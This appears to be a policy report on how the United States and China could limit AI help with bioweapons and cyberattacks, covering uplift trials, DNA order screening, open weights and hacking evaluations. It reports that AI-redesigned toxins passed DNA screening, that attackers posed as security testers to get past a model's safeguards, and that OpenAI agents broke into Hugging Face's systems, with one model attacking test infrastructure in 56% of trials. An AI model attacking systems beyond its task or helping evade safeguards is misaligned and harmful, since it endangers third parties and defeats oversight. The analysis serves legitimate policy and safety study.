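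Better tests would help in the meantime. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts chosen for scientific papers leave out much of the ambiguity of real work. Anthropic is retiring an automated test of DNA design because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

### What the companies report

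Anthropic publishes the most detailed findings, and it uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

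Anthropic says it is difficult to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 passes the lower threshold, but applies the matching safeguards as if it does. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not pass the higher threshold.

The evidence behind that judgement comes largely from people trying to misuse the model under supervision. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. None rated it equal to a world-leading expert, but they rated most of the catastrophic scenarios they developed with it as largely feasible. When Anthropic's own science fellows tried something similar, reviewers found their plans only marginally feasible.

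The model's faults would hinder a novice most. Its plans tended to be optimistic and to understate practical obstacles until someone objected. Some of its figures were guesses, and others were wrong by about a factor of ten. People who knew how to challenge the model caught these errors, while others kept working from them.

By contrast, a harmless exercise suggests that AI may already let a trained biologist work well outside their own specialty, at least on paper. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from those with generalists.

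Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews these documents closely, quotes the results of another planning exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold. That is a serious gap for an agreement between states, because a foreign government can check very little if one company applies the threshold by judgement.

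Less evidence is available from the other companies. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that its models could help people with minimal expertise create biological threats, and notes that Google DeepMind has formal thresholds for higher-risk capabilities. It also reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests, but a refusal rate doesn't measure what a model could do without its safeguards.

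Chinese companies had published even less when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu. Only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested a range of models that month. It could not rule out that most of them belonged in its middle "yellow" zone for biological and chemical risk, which calls for stronger safeguards.

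One test on an ordinary biology question suggests that the Chinese models are not far behind American ones. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded models' answers to a legitimate research question. Two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85% at their highest settings, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question graded by one person is weak evidence about dangerous work. But if open-weight models are nearly as useful as American chatbots, safeguards on those chatbots will inconvenience researchers more than they stop a determined attacker.

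### Inexperience as a barrier

The history of biological weapons supports sceptics who doubt that AI would help much. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even state programmes with large budgets struggled, because practical skill passes slowly from person to person and badly run organisations lose it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s and still failed to make an effective biological weapon. Better instructions would not obviously have solved these problems.

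Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio disagree in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so a lack of experience is a weak defence. Active Site's trial supports them on one point, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to depend on a mentor's teaching. But the novices did much worse on the later tasks, and hardly any completed the core sequence within the eight weeks.

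Both sides may focus too much on novices. A trained biologist already has much of the skill that the participants lacked and can recognise bad advice, so AI might bring such a person closer to a weapon than it would bring an undergraduate. Nobody seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial with trained biologists. Real misuse cases also point toward experts. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, all involving scientists who had used Claude for risky biology, although this does not show that any of them wanted a weapon.

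A chatbot can advise on purchases and logistics, but it cannot supply a laboratory, handle samples or make cells grow faster. Active Site gave its participants the equipment and materials, simplified some procedures and let them do the tasks separately, so they never had to combine the steps into one project. Making a virus is also not the same as having a usable weapon. Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, examines in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* how far current evaluations are from estimating that whole process.

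Automation could reduce the need for manual skill, a barrier that written advice leaves in place. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the instruments. Turner (2026) explains in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies, fixed breakdowns and interpreted some results. The demonstrations did not involve cells or animals, and did not test whether a novice could do dangerous work. Still, the person making the request needs less manual skill than before, and other people supply the skill that is still required.

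### Designing something new

The evidence on design tools is different because their users are experts and nobody has run a comparable uplift trial. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that AI models had designed complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced viable viruses. The models' developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the original training data.

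A success rate of about 5% is useful to a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs. The same approach may not work for viruses that infect people, which are often more complex and much harder to test. The tool also replaced only part of an expert's creativity, and specialists still had to choose the goal, prepare the models and do the laboratory work.

AI-designed proteins are a nearer concern. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that AI can design proteins that bind to human targets far more effectively than natural versions. It also found that the number of biological AI tools was growing, though it called the overall evidence on AI and biological weapons limited and contested. Many of these tools have medical uses, so an agreement could not simply ban them. An agreement that only required chatbot companies to guard against novices would do little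 about a skilled team running a design tool on its own computers.

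## What states could disclose or require to prevent pathogen design

Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still needs physical DNA, which most laboratories buy from commercial suppliers. Governments can control that purchase regardless of which AI model helped with the design. They could also agree to share what they know about dangerous models, require safeguards on models and data, or declare what their laboratories are doing. These options differ mainly in how much each state would have to reveal and whether anyone would notice cheating.

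### Results of dangerous-capability tests

AI companies hold most of the information about what their models can do in biology, and government testing bodies hold some. Governments could usefully exchange short summaries of test results. Each government would name the test, say who ran it and whether the model's safeguards were off, and report whether the result crossed a danger threshold. It would withhold the questions and transcripts because they could show an attacker which parts of pathogen design a model does well.

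A government that hid a bad test result would be hard to catch unless the model was public, and neither side could check the other's unreleased models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American testers can already download them and run any test. Chinese testers have less access to the leading American models, which are closed, and Anthropic blocks users in China. Beijing would therefore learn more from an exchange of test results than Washington would, which gives Washington something to offer but also a reason to hesitate.

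### Safeguards for models, design tools and data

A company that runs its own chatbot can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments require developers to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish the findings and answer to a public agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Congress has not passed such a law. Chinese regulators published a framework in September 2025 that also lists AI help with biological weapons as a risk, but it is only guidance.

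Two governments that agreed on such safeguards could partly check them by sending test requests to each other's public chatbots and seeing which requests the chatbots refuse. Companies could confirm that they have a filter without revealing much, but describing how it works would help people get around it.

Open-weight models largely defeat this approach, because users can remove the safeguards and run the models where nobody sees their requests. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that Chinese models perform about as well as Western ones on tests of dangerous biology but have much weaker safeguards. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, argues that China and the United States both have an interest in managing the risks of open-source biological models together. The obvious rule would be to test models before release and withhold the weights of any that score too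 high on dangerous biology, but this would mostly restrict Chinese companies, which rely on open release far more than their American rivals do.

Beijing would recognise the tactic, because the American arms control specialist James Lewis recalls in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that China used to propose limits in conventional arms talks that covered American weapons but not its own.

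Biological design tools are even harder to control, because no small group of companies controls access to them. American policy mostly does not restrict them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk research does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an "entity of concern", which includes countries of concern such as China. That exception would hinder joint research with China on safer tools.

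Governments could instead restrict the data. Design tools learn from examples, and only a small part of biological data links changes in a virus to how well it spreads or escapes immunity. Laboratories and public databases could limit that part to approved users and leave the rest open. However, a published list of the restricted data would show which data is most dangerous, and the United States and China already use data controls against each other. The US National Institutes of Health cut off Chinese institutions from its controlled databases in April 2025, and China limits exports of its citizens' genetic data. A breach might be discovered only when someone's model showed abilities that the restrictions were meant to prevent.

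### Screening orders for DNA

A supplier screens an order by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. It then fills, delays or refuses the order. Suppliers hold the information, much of which is commercially sensitive because orders reveal what a drug company is working on. Breaches are easier to find than under the other options because an inspector can place a test order and see whether it arrives.

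Screening software flags sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, but AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different, and the redesigned protein may still work. In 2023, Microsoft researchers and the protein designer David Baker used AI to redesign the toxin ricin and submitted the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies. Nearly all of the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

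Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* two years later (2025). They tested several screening programs on AI-redesigned toxins and viral proteins, and thousands of the variants went undetected. Results varied considerably between programs. IDT, a DNA maker that took part, quotes the finding that several programs, including some in use at major suppliers, "could not reliably detect" the redesigned proteins. The software developers then updated their programs. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier account of the same project, gives an average detection rate of 97% after the updates.

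The improvement is real, but the near-total failure of 2023 and the 97% are not directly comparable. The first figure concerned a single toxin at four companies, while the second is an average across programs and counts only the variants that computer measures rated most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful. A reviewer quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press service, saw a bigger challenge ahead in predicting dangerous proteins that people have not yet created. Software that looks for resemblance to known threats would have little to compare them with.

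Describing the problem was also dangerous. The Tech reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised the researchers against distributing their 2023 paper after they showed it to him. They told suppliers in confidence, waited for the updates and then published. They left the most sensitive data with a Swiss-based non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which decides who may see it. Two rival governments would need a similar arrangement. A flaw in screening software affects both Chinese and American suppliers, but an official who reports the flaw to the other side also reveals how to get past the checks.

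### Four sets of rules

National rules on screening are still far apart:

| | Legal force | What suppliers do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Federal policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Screen orders through government-tested software, check customers, report flagged orders | Applies only to purchases by recipients of federal life-science money |
| **China** | No mandatory national screening | Some of the largest suppliers screen voluntarily | The general duties in the Biosecurity Law do not mention orders explicitly |
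| **Britain** | Guidance of October 2024 | Asks suppliers to screen orders and customers | Voluntary |
| **European Union** | Draft Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Would require suppliers to screen orders and customers | Has no force until Parliament and the member states adopt it |

The American policy is the most detailed. From next October, federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software and send trial orders to suppliers. New benchtop machines,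 which print DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job unless approved software has authorised it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years.

Independent testing is the main advance, because suppliers could previously just declare that they complied. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, adds that the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers. But private laboratories can still buy elsewhere, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who doubts that NIST will have the money to do the work in time, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who points out that machines already in laboratories are exempt.

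Congress could extend the rules to the whole market. Bipartisan bills in both chambers would do so, and in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in asking for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

### Laboratories, defence research and outbreaks

Members of the BWC have exchanged yearly declarations since 1987, which are supposed to list their high-containment laboratories, biological defence programmes and any unusual outbreaks. Only about half file in a typical year, and nobody checks the contents. Defence and health ministries hold the information. The most useful parts are also the most sensitive, because a full account of a country's defence research would show which diseases it cannot yet protect its soldiers against.

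The Soviet Union's record shows that a state's declarations can be unreliable. It joined the BWC and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992, after a senior scientist defected. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit its sites, but those visits ended within a few years in disputes over access.

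Many people in the Soviet programme made the opposite mistake, believing that the United States had secretly kept its biological weapons after Nixon gave them up in 1969. Nixon had told the truth, but they had no way to check and continued their own work.

Defence research makes such suspicion hard to dispel. To prepare for an attack, scientists may have to make a small amount of the weapon an enemy would use. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant for growing bacteria, both to study the threat. The United States had not included them in its yearly declarations, and a rival who found them could easily have taken them for a weapons programme. Defence researchers in both countries will now want to know what AI can design, and the direct way to find out is to ask it for designs.

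NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) argues that the AI race adds to the problem. Governments can learn almost nothing about a user's intentions from biological tools, so they judge those intentions from the wider relationship. If American politicians talk of keeping a decisive lead in AI, Beijing may become more suspicious of American biological research too, even though the research itself has not changed.

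Declarations about outbreaks would be the most valuable in an emergency, but the dispute between the United States and China over COVID-19 complicates them. In June 2025 an expert group at the World Health Organization (WHO) said that China had still not supplied the virus sequences from early patients and the information about Wuhan laboratories that the group had requested. The White House blames a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, while a Chinese government paper of April 2025 suggested that the virus may have appeared in the United States first. The WHO's rules oblige countries to report a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but the United States left the organisation in January 2026, which weakened this arrangement between the two countries. A direct promise to warn each other about unusual outbreaks would help restore it. Doctors, travellers and sewage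 tests would expose some breaches, though usually after the disease had begun to spread.

### Trump's AI verification system

The BWC's members once spent six years negotiating a verification protocol of declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American defence work and company secrets.

Trump appeared to reverse that position on 23 September 2025. He told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). In the same speech he attributed the pandemic to reckless experiments (The Washington Times, 2025), which is unlikely to have made the offer more attractive to Beijing. He did not explain what the system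 would do. The Trench, a disarmament research site, found little substance in the offer in a commentary titled *A very thin gruel, indeed*. Fluegel advised the treaty's members to stop studying the details and use the political opening.

They have made little visible use of it. A working group has been negotiating ways to strengthen the BWC ahead of a review conference in 2027. At its August 2026 session, delegates made progress on a body to review new science and technology but remained divided over controls on transferring biological materials, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had five negotiating days left. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that when the group met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still provides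 no way to verify compliance.

An AI system could do part of the job by searching trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and the yearly declarations for inconsistencies. But most of its warnings would be false because, as with missile warning systems, real cases are rare. Suppose 10 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories do weapons work, and the system flags nine of them along with 1% of the innocent ones. It would produce about 109 warnings, and only 9 of them (8%) would be correct.

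Someone would then have to visit the flagged laboratories, but the members have never agreed on visits. Acting without visits is risky. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998 based on satellite images and soil samples. He describes it as a suspected biological weapons site, although the US government publicly linked it to nerve gas, and the evidence for either claim was weak.

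States would also have to trust whoever trained the system and chose its data. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept assessments of its laboratories from a program the other built. A jointly built program might help, but states would still need inspectors.

### The easiest domain or the hardest

Some people think biology is the easiest place to start because terrorists threaten both China and the United States. A terrorist's pathogen would not stop at a border, and neither government would gain from its release. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opening for early cooperation and lists biology, along with cyber attacks, as a logical starting point. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Her view is close to official language, since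 the chair's statement at China's main AI conference in July called for cooperation against terrorists who abuse AI.

Experts from the two countries have gone further. In the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, published in February 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) called for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers. They also said that nobody should ever create "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. The statement came out of Track II dialogue, talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments, so it binds no one. But it shows that a Chinese organisation with official ties can agree to a text on this subject.

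Lewis thinks that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are disconnected from reality, because China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously and neither has had a shock like the Cuban missile crisis. But China had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, and it accepted the incident channel a few weeks after he wrote this in late August, so his view of China looks too pessimistic. His other objection, that peaceful and military biology use much of the same equipment, still stands. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls military AI the most tractable subject for the United States and China, and says that distrust over COVID-19 complicates talks on the misuse of AI. Distrust has also damaged the BWC. In 2022, when Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, China was the only other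 member to vote in favour.

Each side is describing a different part of biology. States share a fear of terrorists and accidents, but they distrust each other over what governments do in their laboratories. A proposal should be easier to agree on the less it involves those laboratories, and screening involves them less than anything else discussed here.

### A joint screening standard

ChinaTalk proposed putting screening on the agenda before the September talks. The two governments would agree on which orders to screen, the minimum length to screen, which pathogens and toxins trigger a review, and what suppliers must know about their customers. Each would then write the standard into its own law. ChinaTalk calls this "demonstrated" cooperation because each country takes a step it wants anyway and lets the other see it.

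The optimists have the better case on this part of the proposal. A government that cheated would gain almost nothing except a small saving for its suppliers. Firms with roughly 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity, including the Chinese companies BGI and GenScript, already screen voluntarily and would probably welcome a rule that bound their cheaper competitors. China's participation matters because it has about a third of the world's suppliers. Neither military would have to give up anything, because a state laboratory can make its own DNA, but for the same reason the standard would offer no reassurance about a state weapons programme.

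Each side would find it difficult to check whether the other is keeping to the standard, partly because compliance can be measured in different ways. Suppose a country has ten suppliers, and the two largest fill 80% of orders. If only those two screen their orders, the country can report that 80% of orders are screened or that 20% of suppliers screen. The share of orders is the better measure of ordinary trade, but a terrorist needs only one of the eight suppliers that don't screen. ChinaTalk notes that companies are reluctant to release data on orders, so governments may end up reporting the number of suppliers.

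Publicly naming the suppliers that fail to screen orders properly would put pressure on them, but it would also show attackers where to buy. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders, and enough secrecy that nobody can easily tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. The two governments could publish national totals and exchange names privately, but each would then have a list of the other's weakest suppliers.

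Test orders are the best check but also the most awkward, because if American officials secretly ordered suspicious DNA from a company in Shenzhen, Chinese police could reasonably treat it as espionage or an attempted crime. The governments would have to agree on the tests beforehand and probably give the job to an outside body, such as IBBIS. The list of dangerous sequences is a more manageable problem. A first version could include only pathogens that both countries already regulate openly, and SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers encrypted screening that hides the list from the supplier and the order from the screener.

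The pessimists are right about the last step, sharing information on suspicious customers. If an American supplier refuses a buyer, the buyer can try a Chinese one, and suppliers cannot see what their customers order elsewhere. To close that gap, each government would have to tell the other about people it is investigating. China has been unwilling to report embarrassing biological incidents to anyone, and the FBI would be reluctant to send names to Beijing. ChinaTalk suggests that each country deal with its own flagged customers at first, which is realistic but leaves the gap open.

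Some of this could happen without an agreement. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to sell to American customers. That incentive is weaker for the Chinese firms that matter most, because a law passed in December 2025 restricts federal spending on biotechnology companies that the US government considers a security concern. A company such as BGI could screen every order perfectly and still lose American customers. An agreement might give Chinese suppliers a better reason to comply. But the United States would first need a rule that covers its own private laboratories, because it can hardly ask China to regulate a whole market while its own rule applies only to recipients of federal grants.

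## Limits on AI systems with strong hacking skills

Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen still needs DNA and a laboratory, but using it to break into a computer network takes little more than an internet connection, so governments have no equivalent of a DNA order to control. They can limit capability by restricting which AI systems developers build, release or share, or limit use by promising not to attack certain targets. Limits on capability also affect criminals, who would ignore a promise between governments, but they take a useful tool away from the people who repair software.

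### One skill for attack and defence

Many break-ins depend on a flaw in software, a mistake that lets an outsider do something the programmer never intended. Attackers search for flaws so they can write exploits, code that takes advantage of them, and defenders search for the same flaws so they can write patches that remove them. Because the search is the same, a developer can't make a model bad at finding flaws for attackers and keep it good at finding them for defenders.

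OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of exploiting known flaws in a browser engine, in which the company's GPT-6 Astra model found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI then began reporting both to the software's maintainers, so the test also helped defenders.

Once someone discovers a software flaw, the attacker has the easier job. Engineers must test a patch and install it on every affected machine, including hospital equipment that nobody has updated for years, while an attacker needs only one machine that they missed. In the long run, software with fewer flaws should favour defenders, so most proposals for restraint try to give defenders more time.

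A limit on building such models would be much harder to accept. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that British government testers think hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A ban on training models that hack well would therefore come close to a ban on training models that program well, which neither country wants.

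### What models could do by late 2026

The most useful public figures come from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute. It measures models by the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 16 minutes. In February, the institute had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure its limit.

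Those tasks are separate puzzles. To test whole attacks, the institute builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and counts how often a model takes one over without human help:

| Range | Defences | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, with a deliberate way in; about 20 hours' work for an expert | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10, Kimi K3 1 of 10 |
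| Doing Life | Basic controls, including live antivirus | Kimi K3.1 Pro 3 of 10, Mythos 5 2 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Many good practices, no deliberate way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The AI Security Institute spent five months building its Zero Energy cyber range and expected it to last much longer than it did. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes models finding routes that the designers had not planted. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

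A real company would be harder to attack than the test network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also switched off the model's safeguards. The result therefore shows what someone with access to the unrestricted model could do. In practice, that means its developer, a government with special access, or someone who stole it.

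AI companies also report strong hacking abilities in their own models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first time it has given a model that rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when told only the goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports more mixed results. On challenges involving real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" class. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Fable 5.1, as having the strongest hacking abilities of any models it had released up to then.

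Sceptics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their arguments, which is that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests. Mythos may well not have been unique, but similar results from another model are a poor reason to doubt that it was dangerous.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

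In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. The model also invented some results, so the attackers had to check its output. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure as the first report of a large-scale espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI. Anthropic published little of the evidence that led it to blame China.

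Booz Allen also mentions reports that suspected Chinese operators used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in mid-August 2026. Booz Allen is an American defence contractor that wants the US government to invest in the same kind of tools, so it benefits if the threat looks large. But states are very likely using these models by now.

The Hugging Face incident in July was an accident that involved no malicious user. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, then built a test of whether its models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing a hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of trials, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Rules about who may use a released model would not have prevented the incident, because it happened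 during OpenAI's own testing.

### Giving defenders access first

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and suppliers of critical software through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later.

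This delays the developer's sales, and Epoch AI puts the cost of Anthropic's programme at more than $100 million. Organisations outside the group remain exposed while others patch. Chinese banks and telecom companies are mostly outside the group, although they benefit when Glasswing members repair software that they also use.

The Chinese government can see that an American model is not on general sale, but it cannot see who has private access or why. An American agency could be using the model to look for ways into Chinese networks. The American government would have the same doubt about a Chinese model available only to selected Chinese companies.

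A second developer can end the head start early by releasing a similar model. GPT-5.5 reached the level of Mythos Preview within weeks. OpenAI could still refuse requests to GPT-5.5 or close accounts, but it would have lost that control if it had published the weights.

### Checking who the users are

Companies can offer hacking functions only to people who prove they work in security, and give everyone else a more cautious model. OpenAI's models refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky. In tests designed to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

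These limits burden honest users most. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work, and that it expected more interruptions at launch than it wanted in the long term. Independent researchers and small foreign companies may find it hardest to prove who they are.

As with safeguards for biology, a rival government can test what the public model refuses, but it can't see the list of approved users or any special version supplied to an intelligence agency.

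A company that did not check its users would attract those the others had turned away, though the checks would still have some value if that company's model were much weaker. Checks would be less effective against governments. The hackers in the 2025 campaign posed as security testers. An identity check might have stopped an amateur from doing that, but a state can supply convincing documents.

### Keeping the strongest weights unpublished

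Neither of these measures works once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer control the safeguards or recall the model. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

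The institute calls this gap preparation time for defenders. The gap is short compared with the pace of progress. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long.

In July, the newest Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, still appeared to be well behind the best American models in hacking ability. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, examined it jointly with the British institute. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in The Last Ones, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It scored 32.2% on a test of writing exploits, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026).

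Moonshot published the weights of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, the closed model Anthropic had released in June. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports three successes in ten for Kimi and two in ten for Mythos 5, too few to say which is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks.

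Three successes in ten is also enough to cause concern. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. If the failures cost about the same, an attacker would spend roughly $140 per success. A real target might notice the failed attempts, but a criminal with many targets could move on to the next one.

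According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately lowered it before publication. A model can be poor at writing new exploits and still be good at working its way through a badly run network, so the British result doesn't prove that this precaution failed. But it suggests that a threshold based on one skill would be too easy to meet. A proper threshold would require tests of whole attacks, preferably with the software and tools that a determined user would add.

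Chinese developers would bear most of the burden, as they would with a threshold for biology. The limits would also hurt some defenders. Xiao recalls that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the Hugging Face incident.

Rivals could check compliance with this rule more easily than with any other, because they can test whatever a company publishes. But they would find a breach only after the model was published, when it could no longer be undone. If six developers held back and a seventh published, any criminal could have the seventh's model within hours. The other six would have given up customers to delay criminals' access by a few months at most.

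### Protecting weights from theft

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can also run the model without safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of saved copies among the steps the company took to protect GPT-6 Astra. Such security costs the developer money and slows its research, because its own staff also find the model harder to reach.

Companies already have a commercial reason to protect their models from theft, and the American government has a strategic one. An agreement would add little unless the weaker companies are careless. Thieves would then target those companies, and stealing a leading model from one of them could undo everyone else's precautions.

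Each government probably regards the other as the most capable potential thief of its model weights. Neither will explain its defences in enough detail for the other to judge them, so a promise to protect weights would be almost impossible to check. They could still compare general standards, such as how many employees may access a complete copy. A promise not to steal weights would be a limit on conduct, like the 2015 US-China agreement on commercial hacking.

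### Reporting flaws to the other side

The two countries run much of the same software, so a flaw that one finds often endangers both. Xiao lists notification of AI-related flaws as one subject on which the governments could usefully communicate. They could go further and share the serious flaws that their AI systems find in widely used products, either with each other or directly with the software's maker.

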